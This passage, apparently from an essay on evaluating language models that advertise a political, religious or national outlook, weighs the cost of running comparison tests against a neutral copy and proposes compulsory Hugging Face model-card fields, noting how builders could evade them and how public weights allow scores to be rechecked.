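Most of this costs little compared with writing the training data. A volunteer project could run the tests on the processor it rented for training, though the neutral copy would roughly double its computing bill. Hugging Face already provides the template for model cards and could make some of these fields compulsory for models that advertise a political, religious or national outlook. Builders could avoid the requirement by not advertising an outlook, or they could fill in the fields dishonestly. But anyone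 who doubts a score can download the model and repeat the test if the weights are public.
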